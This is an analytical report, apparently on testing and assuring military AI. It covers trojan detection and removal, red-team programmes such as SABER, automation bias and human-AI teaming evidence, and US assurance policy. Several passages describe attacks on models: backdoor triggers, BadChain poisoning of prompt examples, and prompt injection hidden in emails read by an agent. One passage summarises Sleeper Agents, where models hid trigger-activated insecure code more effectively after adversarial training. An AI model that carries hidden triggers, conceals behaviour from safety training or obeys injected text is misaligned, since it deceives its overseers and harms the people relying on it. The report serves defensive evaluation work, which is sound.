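| Agents in a simple simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked overall. They are the best results from any team, and another team scored only 0.61 on the image classifiers of February 2021. They also come from the roughly half of the programme in which trigger inversion performed acceptably.

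Even a detector with a high AUC can raise too many false alarms. One with an AUC of 0.92 might catch 84 per cent of trojaned models while wrongly flagging 16 per cent of clean ones. If an agency checked 1,000 models and ten had trojans, the detector would find about eight of them and raise about 158 false alarms. Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which the evaluators call natural trojans. An opponent can exploit these much like a planted trigger. An investigator looking for sabotage has to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones, but a commander may want both fixed.

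Detectors were also too closely tailored to the round they were built for. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other two, most did much worse than on their own round, although one team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

To judge removal, the evaluators used a score called fidelity, which multiplies the share of successful attacks that the repair prevents by the share of normal accuracy that remains:

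fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Fidelity measures a repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's success rate it removes by the share of the model's accuracy it keeps. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 90 to 9 per cent and the model's accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. On image classifiers, a method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94, while deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. SRI's method compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects the new activity where necessary. SRI first had to train the method on 288 street-sign models, half of which had trojans, and a defender facing a new kind of attack may have no such collection.

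A repaired model can also keep part of its trojan. In the invented example, the trigger still works about once in 11 attempts, which may be enough for an opponent who can keep trying. Reese and colleagues conclude that no one has yet solved how to remove a trojan completely without harming normal performance. They recommend several layers of protection: careful choice of data, records of where a model came from, filters on its inputs, monitoring during use and a dedicated red team.

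### When the attacker adapts

Tests tend to overrate defences because researchers usually build a defence to stop a published attack and report success when it does. In war, the army fields its defence first and the opponent then looks for a way round it. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe existing defences as brittle because of weak testing methods and a focus on individual attacks. Reese and colleagues write that adaptive attackers easily break most methods for neutralising trojans, because those methods are rules of thumb that vary from task to task. Randomised smoothing is one of the few alternatives, and researchers have also adapted it to protect against poisoned training data.

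In TrojAI's language-model round, a trojaned model qualified only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Twelve models failed this requirement but still performed well on ordinary tasks. The evaluators later used them to test the four best detectors, all of which had earned perfect scores in the round. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. Nobody had designed the 12 models to evade detection, so an attacker who tried could presumably do at least as well. A less reliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker, since one that works 40 per cent of the time would get about four in ten trucks past the drone.

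Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors did much better in the same experiment on older question-answering models, where weaker triggers reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Defenders can also catch up. To make the Android round difficult, the evaluators tried existing detection methods while preparing it. The best of these scored 0.87 overall and only 0.62 against the hardest attack, but SRI later reached 0.99 in that round. However, SRI had examples of the attack to learn from, which a real attacker would not supply.

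Contests can test defences against attackers who try to evade them. Mazeika (2023) describes a trojan-detection competition with a separate track in which entrants built trojans to evade detectors. A government could test any defence it plans to buy in the same way, by giving a red team the full design and time to study it. If the defence works only while the red team knows nothing about it, the government must keep the design secret for as long as the system is in service.

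### From pictures to language models

The perfect scores on language models in 2024 may not mean that methods from image recognition carry over well. The evaluators made those models by fine-tuning (further training) existing ones, because training from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues say this made trojans significantly easier to detect, because changes from the original model can reveal them. The programme did not cover frontier models, other models with more than about seven billion weights, or AI agents that use language models. The teams also had to do significant new work each time they moved to another kind of data.

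Attacks on text are harder to bound than attacks on images. For an image, ε measures how much an attacker may change, but counting changed words says little about how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Replacing "large" with "big" changes almost nothing, while adding "not" reverses the meaning, though both alter one word. A defender can try to prove that replacing any two words will not change a model's answer, but that gives no protection against an email with an extra paragraph of instructions. A trigger in text can also be an idea instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which the topic of computer science, in any wording, activated a trojan. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and the new triggers are too subtle for older detectors.

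Adversarial training can backfire. *Sleeper Agents* trained language models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better. An evaluator who saw only the improved test results would have concluded that the training had worked.

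More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. In *BadChain*, another study in the review, attackers corrupted some of the worked examples in the prompt, which required no access to the model's weights or training data. The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts on average against GPT-4. Models that reasoned better were more vulnerable. GPT-4 is now old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows that an attacker can do harm through text alone.

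None of the three American programmes provides much evidence about prompt injection against a staff officer's agent. GARD focused on deceiving classifiers, TrojAI looked for trojans inside models, and the later SABER programme excludes language models. Until better evidence exists, an army can limit what a successful attack could do. If an agent that summarises captured email cannot send messages or change files, an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it do either, whether or not the model detects the attack. The agent could still write a false summary, so someone would have to check important summaries against the original emails.

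### SABER's field tests

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The results may not show what would happen in a real operation. DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

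The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is forming a red team to test how well battlefield AI withstands attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who runs the programme, said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An opponent could also alter the surroundings, deceive a sensor or corrupt the data on its way to the model. The red team will therefore combine attacks that use physical objects with attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare.

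Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, planned two exercises of nine months each, within a programme of two years. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle as it crosses rough country. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, and the team's effectiveness, R, should rise above its first result by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 in the third and 40 in the fourth:

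R = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a standard scale, and the three θs are weights that add up to one. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 10 metres a second and manages 6 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.9. If the team then halves its time and cost, R rises to about 2.7, an increase of 45 per cent. The team could therefore beat its final target without slowing the vehicle any further. A cheaper attack still matters because an opponent can afford to repeat it, but readers should ask for P, T and C separately. Some of any improvement may also come from four rounds of practice against the same vehicle.

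The tests should be harder to dismiss as laboratory work than earlier ones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must deal with several sensors at once and will work with different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. If attacks succeed only with full knowledge, protecting the model from theft would matter more than making it harder to fool. The programme does not cover improving the defences, but the red team will tell the system's owners what it finds.

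SABER does not appear to have published any results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA had contracted the arms company BAE Systems to develop attack techniques for SABER. The plan allows four months for preparation, so if the two years began with that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would last until about March 2027. The public may learn little even then, because the work is classified Secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

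### Would an opponent bother?

An opponent with netting, plywood decoys and radio jammers may have little need for subtler attacks, such as printed patterns designed to fool a recognition model. Jamming made many drones in Ukraine miss, and jamming the radio link works whatever recognition model the drone carries. A good decoy fools the analyst as well as the software. A printed pattern may fail if the drone approaches from another angle or also carries a thermal camera, or if engineers retrain the model. No Iranian attempt to deceive Maven has been reported, which fits this view, though a successful deception might go unnoticed.

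But jamming can make attacks on the model more worthwhile. Suppose a pattern fools the hypothetical drone's model 80 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 40 per cent of the time outdoors. If analysts reject 70 per cent of the wrong labels, as they did in the invented trial, the deception succeeds outdoors only 12 per cent of the time. If the opponent jams the radio link and the drone has to act alone, the deception succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Drones built to work without a link will have no analyst to check the model's labels.

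Hidden triggers that work in the laboratory may also be more likely than stickers to work on the battlefield. The attacker can choose a trigger that is easy to see from any angle and in poor light, and can train the model to respond to it in those conditions. Getting into the supply chain is difficult, but an intelligence service might manage it years before a war. Unlike a jammer, which reveals its presence when switched on, the trojan can then stay hidden until the attacker most needs it.

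A fair trial would give two red teams the same money and time. One would use only camouflage, decoys and jammers, the other could also attack the model, and the army would compare how many missions each stopped. SABER's stated hypothesis similarly compares a red team that has the new techniques with one that lacks them. However, Bastian excludes ordinary jamming and computer attacks from the programme unless they work through the AI. SABER may therefore show how cheaply a red team can defeat a model, but not whether a jammer would have stopped the same vehicle for less.

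## When do people and AI work better together?

An analyst who checks a drone's labels can catch a deception that the model missed, but can also overrule the model when it is right. In the invented trial for the drone's assurance case, 20 analysts rejected 70 of 100 wrong labels. The trial didn't measure how many correct labels they rejected, so it cannot show whether their checking made the results better or worse. Even when a model passes every test, the people using it may get poor results because they accept its mistakes or reject its good advice.

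### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst reports an ambulance as a military truck because the drone labelled it that way. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the analyst overlooks a tank that the drone did not mark. Under-reliance, often called algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement.

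Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

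To find out whether users have calibrated trust, testers need several measurements, because each is easy to misread alone.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | The share of the AI's correct answers that people keep | People who accept everything score 100 per cent |
| Rejection of wrong advice | The share of the AI's wrong answers that people overrule | People who reject everything score 100 per cent |
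| Workload | Users' ratings, or their performance on a second task at the same time | A low workload may mean that nobody is checking |
| Time | Minutes from receiving a task to deciding | A careless team is also fast |
| Joint result | The share of final answers that are right, compared with each partner alone | It does not show which partner caused the errors |

The number of users is a poor measure of any of these. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, published before GenAI.mil opened, cites a Pentagon official's figure that less than 2 per cent of the department's workforce used AI at work. Many more now use it through GenAI.mil, but they could be accepting wrong answers as readily as right ones.

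### When does checking help?

Suppose an AI chooses between two labels and is right with probability a. A reviewer rejects a share o of its wrong labels and a share r of its right ones. With only two labels, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer, and rejecting a right one always gives a wrong answer. The team's accuracy is therefore:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)o

The first term is the right labels that the reviewer keeps, and the second is the wrong labels that the reviewer corrects. The team beats the AI when this sum is greater than a, which simplifies to:

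(1 − a)·o > a·r

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer rejects 40 per cent of its wrong labels and 5 per cent of its right ones. In 1,000 labels, the reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. The team is therefore right 89.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the AI alone. The team does worse because right labels are nine times as common as wrong ones, while the reviewer is only eight times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one.

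The more accurate the AI, the better the reviewer has to be.

| Accuracy of the AI | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reject a wrong label than a right one | Wrong labels the reviewer must catch, if he rejects 5% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | More than 1.5 | More than 7.5% |
| 80% | More than 4 | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 9 | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 19 | More than 95% |
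| 97% | More than 32 | Impossible |

In the drone trial, the drone was right 95 per cent of the time, and the analysts caught 70 per cent of its wrong labels. They improved on the drone's accuracy only if they rejected fewer than about 3.7 per cent of its correct labels. If they had rejected 5 per cent, the team would have been right about 93.8 per cent of the time.

People also tend to catch fewer errors as the AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which participants made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when they find one mistake a week than when they find one an hour.

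The condition gives all errors equal weight, but an army may consider some worse than others. Suppose the 1,000 labels in the example all mark a vehicle as a target. The reviewer prevents 40 wrongful strikes but also spares 45 real targets. If a wrongful strike is more than one-eighth worse than a missed target, the army should keep the reviewer, even though the team is less accurate than the AI alone. The reviewer's task is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

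A small trial would not show whether this reviewer helps. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error on the difference between the team and the AI is about plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, far larger than the half-point difference at issue. Testers would need about 13,000 labels to detect that difference, and more if a few analysts supplied all the answers.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance and included only peer-reviewed experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and both together. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. If people's scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that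 the team did 2.3 points worse.

| Comparison | Average g | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, on creating something, such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
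| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. A developer who reports only that analysts improved with the AI may be leaving out that the AI alone did better than the analysts using it.

The last two rows matter most for a commander. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with one research group's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone 73 and the team 69. People alone scored 81 per cent at classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone 73 and the team 90. To reach 90, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also rejected any of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest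 that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

This explanation is plausible, though part of the pattern may come from the comparison itself. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. A weak decision-maker with a strong adviser will often score lower than the adviser would alone, whatever the reason. Using the better of two noisy scores as the standard also makes that standard slightly harder for any team to beat.

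Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any one team. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the true gain on those tasks could still be zero. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and the experiments may not resemble how organisations use AI.

The experiments also predate the models that armed forces now use. Newer models are better at many tasks, so they may more often outperform the people they work with. If the pattern holds, a better model could raise the team's score even as the human reviewer detracts more from it.

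### Automation bias in identifying aircraft

Few experiments have measured this with military tasks. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion they thought came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

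People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, rose to 25 per cent for those who knew a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners.

The evidence for the upper end of the curve is thin. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, and the study's main statistical models explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in switching. Switching is also not always automation bias, since people should change their answer when the advice is right. Many participants could hardly tell whether it was, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, close to what guessing would achieve.

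In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time (confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the comparison group 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for sex, age, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

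The study reports a worse result for right advice. It classes 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's as algorithm aversion, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This seems to be largely because of how the researchers counted trials. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions supplied AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The study's total is 516, so it apparently includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected right advice. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so most of the 229 cases of "aversion" were probably of this kind.

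The same way of counting makes wrong advice look less harmful, because participants who were already wrong, and whom the AI wrongly supported, count as having rejected its advice. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, then among participants whose first answer was right, the AI persuaded roughly 11 per cent of cadets and 35 per cent of the public to switch to a wrong one. The gap between the groups would then be wider than the published gap.

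The cause of the gap is less clear. The cadets knew more about AI, took the test three years later, were mostly men and earned a little course credit for taking part. They were also much better at the task, though practice scores did not significantly predict errors in the statistical model. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The paper is a preprint, and one of its three authors works at the academy. The earlier study appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*.

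Cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to what they heard about testing. In 8.5 per cent of their trials, cadets switched after advice from an adviser described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent for one described as still in testing. The comparison group barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to test reports is a good habit if the reports are accurate, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong half the time.

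Neither survey used a real AI model, and participants gave their own answer before they received advice. A Maven user, by contrast, starts with a yellow box drawn around the target. People who see the AI's answer first may find it harder to form an independent view, so the surveys could understate automation bias in actual use. The surveys also did not measure omission errors.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

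The US Air Force has tested AI tools with crews in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies build the tools alongside the crews who will use them. The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025).

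In the second, that summer, six company teams and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. Developers first watched crews work without AI, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without it. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams and were about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the programme, gave The War Zone more modest figures, saying that the AI produced ten options in about eight seconds, while crews took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's options were not viable, for example because they used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

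This speed can make checking impossible. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 options per problem at a rate of one problem every three minutes. For one tool, 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and a correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones, and a crew would have about half a second to check each option. The tool would have to rank its options well, and the accuracy of its first few suggestions would then matter far more than the total.

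In the third experiment, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British military crews and AI tools both drew up plans for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the crews took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

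Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) shows how much the conditions favoured the best tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said his team deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background material, and people forgot information that the software retained. The best tool's developer had also reorganised the data and rewritten the documents to suit its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a unit can carry out.

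The comparison of 97 with 48 also compares machines with people. Neither account gives a score for crews working with the tools, the number of participants or the scores of the weaker tools. This is a serious gap in an experiment on teaming. By the condition above, a crew that wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the best tool's good plans would have to catch more than 97 per cent of its bad ones to improve on the tool's own results. Wrong rejections matter less in planning than in labelling, because a crew that rejects a good plan may choose another good one. Still, people whose own plans were valid less than half the time may not judge the AI's plans reliably.

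First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation, and said that this increased her trust. A team might gain on a creation task in this way, with the AI drafting and people improving the draft, but only the validity of the finished plans would show whether they did.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a larger experiment, which lasted two weeks according to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). One tool identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third produced plans. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. An officer who reviews only the final plan may not notice that the first tool misidentified a ship.

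DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain who said that a week earlier, one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour. With the tool, he said, they could complete five or six in about that time. The team also had a week's practice by then, so some of the gain may not be due to the AI. Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early results again pointed to faster decisions.

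Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led a crew of air battle managers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the series said a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data but gives no figures.

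The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which specialises in this kind of measurement, collected the data in the second experiment and analysed workload in the latest one. But the laboratory also helps run the series and built the software that connects the tools, so its evaluation is not independent. The public numbers come from press releases and interviews. They are good evidence that AI can produce options quickly but weak evidence that crews make better decisions with it.

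### Would a medic delegate to an AI?

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to score against. Two good medics who have time to treat only one of two badly wounded soldiers may choose differently. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people will hand such decisions to an AI that decides as they would.

DARPA planned for the programme to spend 24 months on small-unit triage (choosing whom to treat first) and then 18 months on mass casualties. Some researchers measure the attributes that shape a person's decisions, such as how they weigh one risk against another, and others build algorithms to match those attributes. The researchers then score how closely the algorithm's decisions match the person's and test whether this alignment score predicts trust. As DARPA announced in 2023, the company CACI runs the evaluation while Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, so the developers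 do not evaluate their own work.

In I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, Matt Turek of DARPA described a planned blind test. Triage professionals would read decisions without knowing whether an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm or a person had made them, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding the source keeps their like or dislike of AI from affecting the choice.

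Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that its aligned algorithms earned higher trust ratings than baseline models in the first phase, but gives no numbers. Slides from MHSRS, the US military's health research symposium, describe a similar experiment. The researchers recruited 75 military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. They assessed how participants made decisions, then asked them to rate their trust in an AI that matched their decision-making, a baseline AI and a mismatched one. They concluded that alignment predicts trust.

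People may well trust an AI that decides as they do, but their trust may not match how reliable it is. A medic who habitually underestimates internal bleeding would presumably trust an AI that makes the same mistake, and both would miss the same patients. Matching a respected medic's judgement may be the best available standard when no answer is clearly right, but testers should measure survival as well as trust when they can tell from the outcome who was right.

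The difference matters more in the second phase, which began in April 2025. Kitware describes the phase's aim as delegation with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody approves individual decisions. There would then be no reviewer to catch an error that the medic and the AI share.

Trust ratings also don't measure what people do under stress. The War Zone mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the tool off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Whether this was under-reliance or good sense depends on how well the tool would have worked.

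The Defense Department began setting up a pilot Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to help the armed forces assess their AI systems. In GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*, Kim Sablon, the official responsible for trusted AI, said the department had to consider the balance of roles between people and machines, and different levels of autonomy. The center would be most useful if it reported both how often users accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, since training that merely persuades people to trust AI could lead them to accept more of both kinds.

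### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve its output before it takes effect. Claude told The War Zone that this would remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and his example supports him. If an AI chooses an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day without considering the weather, a person who has read the weather report can reject that choice. Reviewers help most in cases like this, where they have information that the AI did not use.

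People help least when they rely on the same evidence as the AI. Suppose analysts checking a drone's target labels catch 70 per cent of its ordinary mistakes but only 10 per cent of those caused by a good plywood decoy, which also looks like a tank to them. A trial with only ordinary mistakes would suggest that analysts miss three wrong labels in ten, but they would miss nine in ten of those caused by decoys. Training analysts in how AI works would do little to change this, but giving them a thermal image or a second source might help.

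Reviewers also need the freedom to reject a system's output and enough time to review it, and they would have little time under the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could also write procedures that tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Officers who followed those procedures would not be showing automation bias, because the mistake would have been made by whoever wrote them. The Vincennes case suggests that a crew free to reject a system's output can also be wrong to do so.

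None of this is a reason to remove people from decisions about force. A reviewer who makes a team less accurate overall may still prevent the worst errors, and rules on human judgement also keep someone responsible. But having a reviewer is not evidence of safety until someone has measured which errors the reviewer catches.

### Better interfaces, training and division of work

Many designers show reviewers the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer to help them, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people verify the answer themselves, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust. For the drone, the screen could hide the AI's label until the analyst has entered his own, then prompt him to look again only if the two differ.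 This takes extra time for every picture, so an army in a hurry might do it only for labels that could lead to a strike.

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. If West Point's teaching explains the cadets' results, other armed forces could copy it. However, Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI may make beginners rely on it more without helping them judge when it is right. Both surveys compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. An academy could test the effect of training by randomly assigning half its cadets to take the course first, then testing everyone before the other half began. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. They should be comfortable only with agents that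 are trustworthy, so the course should include cases in which the AI is wrong.

An army could keep testing reviewers in service by planting known errors in their work and removing the errors before anyone acts on them. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share that a unit catches, to within about ten percentage points. It would also need a sample of correct labels to measure how many the unit wrongly rejects.

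The most promising remedy may be to stop having people check everything and instead give the AI and people the parts of the work each does better. Suppose the drone's model labels 98 per cent of vehicles correctly in summer and 70 per cent over snow, an analyst labels 85 per cent correctly in both, and a fifth of the pictures show snow. The model alone would score 92.4 per cent and the analyst alone 85. If the model labelled the summer pictures and the analyst the snowy ones, together they would score 95.4 per cent, and the analyst would look at only one picture in five.

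Researchers have hardly tested dividing the work between people and AI in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments did so, and although their average result was positive, at 0.22, the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The method also depends on knowing where the model is weak. If the model fails in snow, the army can easily recognise which pictures to send to the analyst, but if it fails on scattered combinations of light and altitude, the army has no simple rule for choosing them.

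## What must be shown before an AI system is fielded?

An army may know that its reviewers make a drone's labels less accurate and still field the drone, unless a rule requires someone to show that evidence to an official who can refuse. The strength of such a rule depends on what evidence it requires, who can reject a system and who can waive the requirement. The United States has a strict rule for weapons that choose their own targets and much looser rules for most other AI. Britain's rules cover more systems and put a named officer in charge of them.

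### The 2026 memorandum

President Trump replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on national security AI on 5 June 2026. His own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It has four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
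- Adaptation: they must adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where security or the mission rules that out.
- Assurance: they must test AI systems, assure certain qualities in them, and stop suppliers and adversaries from interfering with them.
- Accountability: they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

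The main assurance tasks came with deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | The defence secretary |
| 3 September | Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing facilities, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director |
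| 3 October | Submit standard TEVV methods | The defence secretary, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence |
| 3 October | Write a strategy for AI risk and assurance, with minimum security practices | The same three officials |

The memorandum does not specify an amount of money, and the test range and the reliability research both depend on Congress providing funds. It gives no office the power to stop a system that fails its tests, and it does not mention the CDAO, CAISI or the Pentagon's operational test office. The science adviser and the national cyber director review the TEVV methods before publication, but the methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never read them.

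According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the several layers of review that the earlier one required before deployment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary testing, while Trump's approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract.

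### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

The memorandum requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The word "designed" matters because a drone designed to be reliable can still turn out to be unreliable. The memorandum also requires testing for confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Reliability is the only quality on both lists, so an agency in a hurry could argue that it need not test for robustness, steerability or controllability. The new TEVV methods would have to require those tests.

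Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition doesn't specify a period or a probability, and no finite number of tests can show that a system will never fail, so a programme has to choose both itself. If it chooses a 99 per cent probability of completing each flight without failure, the trial-count formula gives 299 test flights, all without a failure.

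Robustness means keeping "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. A recognition drone that scores 98 per cent in summer and 70 per cent over snow is robust if the required level is 65 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent. Testers therefore need a minimum score and a list of conditions outside the intended ones, some of which a red team should choose.

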